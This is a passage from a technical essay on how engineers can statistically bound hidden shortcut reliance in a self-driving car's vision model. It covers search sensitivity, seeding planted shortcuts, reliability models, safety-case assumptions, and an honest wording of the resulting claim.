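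The engineers should measure *s* per drive rather than per frame. A search that misses 40% of the affected frames at random would still detect nearly every affected drive, because each one contains hundreds of affected frames. The correction is needed when a search misses whole drives, for example because glare spoils every attribution map in them.

Clustering adds another difficulty because one case rarely forms a group. Suppose the analysts notice a shortcut only once it has appeared in five drives. Finding nothing then means at most four drives contained it, and the 3 in the rule becomes 9.15. The overall limit triples to 0.46%, even if the maps show every case. To keep the lower figure, the engineers would have to inspect isolated maps as well as the groups.

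### Kinds of shortcut that the search cannot expose

Dividing by *s* works only if the search catches some cases of a shortcut and misses others. But a method may miss every case of certain shortcuts. For example, attribution maps may never reveal that a model relies on the overall blur or colour of the image, however many frames the engineers explain.

Let *q* be the probability that an unknown shortcut is of a kind that the method can expose. If the model has such a shortcut with prevalence *p*, the chance of finding nothing is

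$$\Pr(\text{nothing found})=(1-q)+q\,(1-sp)^n$$

The first term covers shortcuts the method can't expose, and the second covers those it could have exposed but happened not to. More observations shrink only the second term, so the chance of finding nothing never falls below 1 − *q*.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine dataset versions with known cues, and in five of them it gave usable groups for every rare combination of class and cue. Taking *q* = 5/9 from this is only an illustration, since the cues weren't a random sample of shortcuts and none of the datasets showed traffic. The table uses this value, a prevalence of 0.5% and *s* = 60%:

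| Independent observations | Chance of finding nothing although the shortcut exists | Factor by which an empty search multiplies the odds against it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.6% | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.2% | 2.12 |
| 1,996 | 44.6% | 2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 44.4% | 2.25 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no shortcut, the engineers are certain to confirm none, provided their interventions rule out false alarms. If there is one, the middle column gives the probability that they find nothing. An empty search therefore multiplies the odds against a shortcut by 1 divided by that probability, a factor that can't exceed 1/(1 − *q*) = 9/4 = 2.25.

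An engineer who put the probability of a shortcut at 50% before the search should still put it at 31% afterwards. One who started at 80%, a reasonable estimate for a model trained by imitation, should end at 64%. Nearly all of this drop comes from the first thousand observations.

The value of *q* is very uncertain. Five successes in nine trials give a 95% interval of 21% to 86%, so the largest possible factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.3. Even that interval is too narrow, because eight of the nine versions are pairs made from the same four datasets. The estimate of 5/9 may also be too high for a blind search, because Delzer and Bender knew which cues they were looking for.

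This floor also affects the rule of three. If *q* is below 95%, the chance of finding nothing always exceeds 5%, so no number of frames can support a 95% limit on shortcuts of every kind. If *q* is 97%, the second term can contribute at most 2 percentage points, which raises the engineers' limit from 0.25% to 0.32%.

A second method helps if it has different blind spots. Two methods with *q* = 5/9 and unrelated blind spots would both miss a shortcut with probability (4/9)², or 20%, which raises the largest factor from 2.25 to about 5. But pixel maps and concept relevances from the same backward pass probably share many blind spots, and if they shared all of them, the factor would stay at 2.25. Directly editing a named cue is a better complement. The engineers already have such a test for the car ahead, so they don't need to rely on the empty search for that cue.

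### Planting shortcuts to measure the search

Software testers have long used error seeding to estimate how many errors they miss. They plant errors in a program and count how many their tests catch. If the tests catch 15 of 20 planted errors and three real ones, the testers estimate that the program had 3/0.75 = 4 real errors, so one remains.

The formula doesn't work for an empty search. If the testers find no real errors, the estimate is zero whether they caught 15 planted errors or two. The engineers should therefore use planted shortcuts only to measure *q* and *s*. They can estimate *q* as the share of planted kinds that analysts discover. For the discovered kinds, they can estimate *s* as the share of affected drives that analysts recognise.

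Measuring *q* precisely takes a lot of retraining, because each kind of planted shortcut needs at least one retrained copy of the model. Finding 15 of 20 planted kinds gives an estimate of 75%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 91%. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is at least 95%, the engineers would need to plant about 60 different kinds and find every one, according to the rule of three applied to the misses. Planting several kinds in one copy would reduce the retraining, but a conspicuous cue could hide the others.

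The engineers also have to check that each copy uses its planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the class associated with the cue, and counted how often the model switched to that class. They treated a model as relying on the cue if it switched in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it switched in fewer than 10%. For a grey square planted in braking scenes, the equivalent measure would be the share of non-braking frames in which adding the square makes the copy brake.

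A threshold like 85% keeps the experiment clean but selects strong shortcuts. A real shortcut may influence the plan only when the other evidence is weak, and would be harder to notice. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes a general problem with error seeding, which assumes that planted faults are as hard to detect as the program's own. It asks how anyone could ensure this for a neural network, given the size of vision models and the complexity of the visual world.

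An experiment with a simulated car shows how the choice of faults can distort the result. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) prepared 20 faults, such as halving the distance at which the car could see road markings. The car's software was immature, and the car had an accident in about a third of runs even without a planted fault. Hawkins and Alexander used only the seven faults that were easy to trigger so that the effects would stand out.

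Hawkins and Alexander then compared random test maps with maps chosen to cover many different situations. Both methods found all seven faults, and 20% of the random maps exposed all seven at once. They concluded that the faults may have been too easy to find to reveal a real difference between the methods. Some detections were also spurious, because an accident caused by the car's ordinary defects counted as a detection if a planted fault had been active in the same run. Even if all seven detections were genuine, they would show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate for such faults is above 65%.

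*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) explains that how well a planted software fault represents a real one depends on the change made to the code, its location, the conditions that activate it, the context and the way the program then fails. A grey square in a fixed corner differs from the old city model's shortcut in nearly all of these respects. Planted cues made of ordinary traffic resemble that shortcut more closely, especially if some are active only in rain or low sun. The engineers should report detection rates separately for fixed marks, road users and whole-image properties, because an average over all three depends on how many of each they planted.

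The people who designed the search shouldn't also choose the cues, because they will tend to plant what they expect to find. Hawkins and Alexander point out a similar problem in software testing, where testers may share the programmers' wrong assumptions and so miss the faults those assumptions cause. The analysts shouldn't know the cues either. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts couldn't detect them with any of the explanation methods tested. Among those who were warned, only a concept-based method helped, and only for visible cues.

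The engineers already have one realistic test case, the old city model, which relied on the car ahead. They can give that model to analysts who don't know about the problem and see whether they find it. Every shortcut that someone later discovers on the road can become another test. These cases are real, but they don't represent the shortcuts that nobody has discovered.

### Reliability models that add up local results

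Another line of research moves from single inputs to a claim about the whole domain by adding up error rates. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) introduced the approach. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended it to images in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and tested it on underwater and ground vehicles.

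They divide all possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. For each cell *i*, they estimate the model's error rate λᵢ by running it on random inputs from that cell. They also estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input in real use falls there. These probabilities together form the operational profile, and the overall error rate is

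$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Suppose a classifier has two cells. One receives 90% of inputs and has an error rate of 0.1%, and the other receives 10% and has an error rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

Unlike an explanation, a local error rate is a number that engineers can weight and add. But the approach needs a correct answer for every cell, including those without data. For those cells, Dong and colleagues use the model's most frequent answer, assuming the model does better than guessing. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts that answer as correct. This may partly explain why, in one of their synthetic tests, the method estimated an error rate of only 0.83%, with an upper limit barely higher, although the model got 8.0% of test points wrong.

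The space of possible camera images has far too many cells to check each one. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight, estimated the operational profile in that smaller space, and tested small neighbourhoods around randomly selected images. The method depends on seven assumptions, including that the data represent real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They concede that independence is hard to justify in practice.

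The approach also addresses a different question from a search for shortcuts. With the old city model, slight changes to the pixels didn't alter what the car ahead was doing. Wherever that car's movement matched the light, the plan was right and stayed right under such changes, so the local error rate would have been close to zero. Only frames in which the car's movement didn't match the light would have added to the error rate. If the shortcut affected 4% of driving and caused an error in one of every 200 of those frames, it would have added 0.02 percentage points.

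That figure is right for a safety claim as long as the operational profile stays the same. In a city where drivers run red lights four times as often, the same model's contribution would be 0.08 points, and there would have been no sign of this in the first city's estimate. Shortcut evidence is useful in a safety argument mainly for judging whether measured error rates will hold in other conditions.

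*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) objects to failure rates of this kind. Hardware parts wear out at random, whereas software fails systematically because of its design, so measuring random failures does little to uncover the design problems that cause systematic ones.

Pai answers part of this objection. A trained model that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes entirely from which inputs occur. A failure rate can therefore legitimately describe the model in a given environment, but it doesn't show that every car in the fleet has the same weakness. If low sun at one junction triggers a shortcut, it can do so for every car that passes that evening. A separate limit for each important condition captures more of this than one overall rate.

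### Putting the result into a safety argument

Dong and colleagues write their safety cases as claims supported by arguments and evidence. They replace a vague top-level claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe", with specific requirements. They also turn each assumption in the argument into a claim that needs its own evidence.

The engineers should decide what they intend to claim before they start searching. In a review of methods for animal disease surveillance, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) list four things that veterinarians must fix in advance to show that a region is free of a disease: the definition of a case, the population, the period, and the lowest prevalence the search must be able to detect. For the city model, a case is a frame in which an intervention confirms reliance on a shortcut, the population is the service's planned driving, and the period is the year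 for which the manufacturer makes the claim.

The prevalence should follow from the harm the manufacturer is prepared to accept. If the engineers choose it after the search, they will probably choose whatever their data support. Meletis and colleagues describe one way to decide how much searching is enough, which is to minimize the sum of the search's cost and the expected cost of missing something. A shortcut that makes the car brake a little early would then justify a much smaller search than one that takes it through red lights.

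For the empty search on 400 drives, the main assumptions might look like this. The figures from planted shortcuts are invented:

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The drives represent future driving | Random selection from the planned service | Vehicle logs show twice as much driving on rainy nights |
| The frames are worth 1,996 independent ones | Correlation measured for the old model's shortcut | Evidence that a likely shortcut lasts for whole drives |
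| The search recognises 60% of affected drives | Planted shortcuts | A much lower rate for cues made of traffic |
| One recognised case is enough | Analysts inspect isolated maps individually | Analysts notice planted cues only after several drives |
| The search can expose most kinds of shortcut | Analysts found 15 of 20 planted kinds | A real shortcut that the search missed despite many cases |
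| The released model is the tested one | Identical weights and image processing | Any difference between the two |

The published argument should include the right-hand column. If the manufacturer decides only afterwards what would count against the claim, it can explain away almost any finding.

One confirmed shortcut on the road would refute a claim of absence, but it wouldn't by itself contradict a limit of 0.25%. The engineers would have to estimate how much driving it affects. The limit may still hold if the figure is 0.01%, but it is wrong if the figure is 1%. At 1%, the 400 drives almost certainly included cases that the search overlooked, so the engineers should go back to their recordings. They would then have to lower their estimate of *q* or *s* and revise every other claim that relies on it.

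### Retraining, a wider ODD and the passage of time

Retraining invalidates the entire result, because the explanations, groups and interventions all describe the old network. Even if a small update leaves the plans on the recorded frames unchanged, the model's strategies may still have changed, since two networks can agree on all of those frames and differ elsewhere. The engineers also need to recheck the detection rates, which they measured on copies of the old model.

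The recordings, the condition tags and the edited scenes remain usable, so a second search takes less work than the first. But the engineers can't keep using the same 400 drives. If they keep finding shortcuts, retraining the model and searching again until nothing turns up, they will have selected a model that appears free of shortcuts on those drives. The final empty search therefore needs new drives, as the first one did.

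Widening the ODD leaves the old result valid for the old conditions, provided the model hasn't changed. Suppose the first claim excluded snow and the manufacturer wants to include it, at 5% of future driving. Without evidence from snow, the model could be relying on a shortcut in all snowy driving, so the overall limit rises from 0.15% to 0.95 × 0.15% + 5%, or 5.1%. Twelve snowy drives without a case would lower the limit for snow to 5% and the overall limit to about 0.4%. The overall limit is guaranteed only if both limits hold, so the combined confidence may be as low as 90%.

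A claim can also become outdated even when neither the model nor the ODD specification changes. The service may expand into new districts, a city may replace its traffic lights, or drivers may change their habits. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously estimating the operational profile from vehicle data and using statistical tests to detect sudden changes. For the city model, the engineers could set a threshold in advance, such as a doubling of any condition's share of driving, and suspend the claim when the logs show that a condition has reached it.

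Herd and colleagues propose updating the evidence after release too. In their framework, a component can run in the background without controlling the vehicle, and each observation updates only the estimate for the situation in which it occurred. If the weather in a recording is uncertain, the framework divides the observation between the possible situations. It also reports the remaining uncertainty for each situation as a separate number, which for a simple yes-or-no outcome is

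$$u=\frac{2}{\text{observations}+2}$$

The value of *u* is 1 for a situation with no observations and 0.03 after 60 independent observations. A rainy night and a dry day could have the same estimated prevalence but very different values of *u*, so a reviewer can see which estimates rest on little data. The formula counts observations but ignores what a method cannot detect, so *u* could be small even if the search cannot expose the shortcut in question.

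An expiry date on the claim guards against changes that nobody monitors. The engineers have no formula for choosing the date, but one year is a sensible maximum if the evidence comes from one year of driving, because nobody has checked how the next year will differ.

### Two ways to word the same result

A press office might describe the search like this:

> An explainability analysis of 720,000 frames confirmed that our model relies only on valid cues throughout its operational design domain.

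This sentence states that there are no shortcuts, but a finite search can only show that we found none. Giving the number of frames suggests more precision than 400 drives can provide. The sentence also leaves out how well the search works, and because it names neither a version nor a date, the manufacturer could keep repeating it after every update.

The engineers could defend the following version, in which the dates and the version number are invented:

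> We searched version 2.1 of the city model for shortcuts, using 400 drives recorded from November 2025 to October 2026 and chosen at random from the service's planned driving. We grouped attribution maps from one frame per second, inspected isolated maps individually and tested suspicious cases by editing the scene. We did not confirm any shortcut. In a blind test of the same procedure, we found 15 of 20 planted kinds of shortcut and, for those kinds, recognised 60% of the affected drives. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between frames of the same drive, we conclude with 95% confidence that the model relies on kinds of shortcut we can detect at this rate in less than 0.25% of driving time. For rainy nights alone, the limit is 8%. We make no claim about kinds that the procedure cannot detect. This statement expires on 31 October 2027, or earlier if the model, its sensors or its operational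 design domain change.

This wording is much less reassuring, and a manufacturer may be reluctant to publish it. But a reviewer can check every number in it and recalculate the limit under different assumptions. With a correlation of 1, for example, the 0.25% would become 1.25%.

For medical studies that report no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. A reviewer of the city model can begin with the same two questions and then ask for details:

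- What driving does the percentage refer to, and how did the engineers choose drives from it?
- How many separate drives and places does the evidence include, overall and for each condition in the claim?
- Did the engineers define a case and choose the limit before they saw any results?
- Who chose the planted shortcuts, and did the analysts know what they were looking for?
- Which planted shortcuts did the analysts miss, and what did those have in common?
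- Which suspicious groups did the analysts dismiss without changing the scene and measuring the plan?
- How many earlier searches found something, and did the engineers use the same drives again after retraining?
- What has changed in the model, the vehicle or the service since the search?
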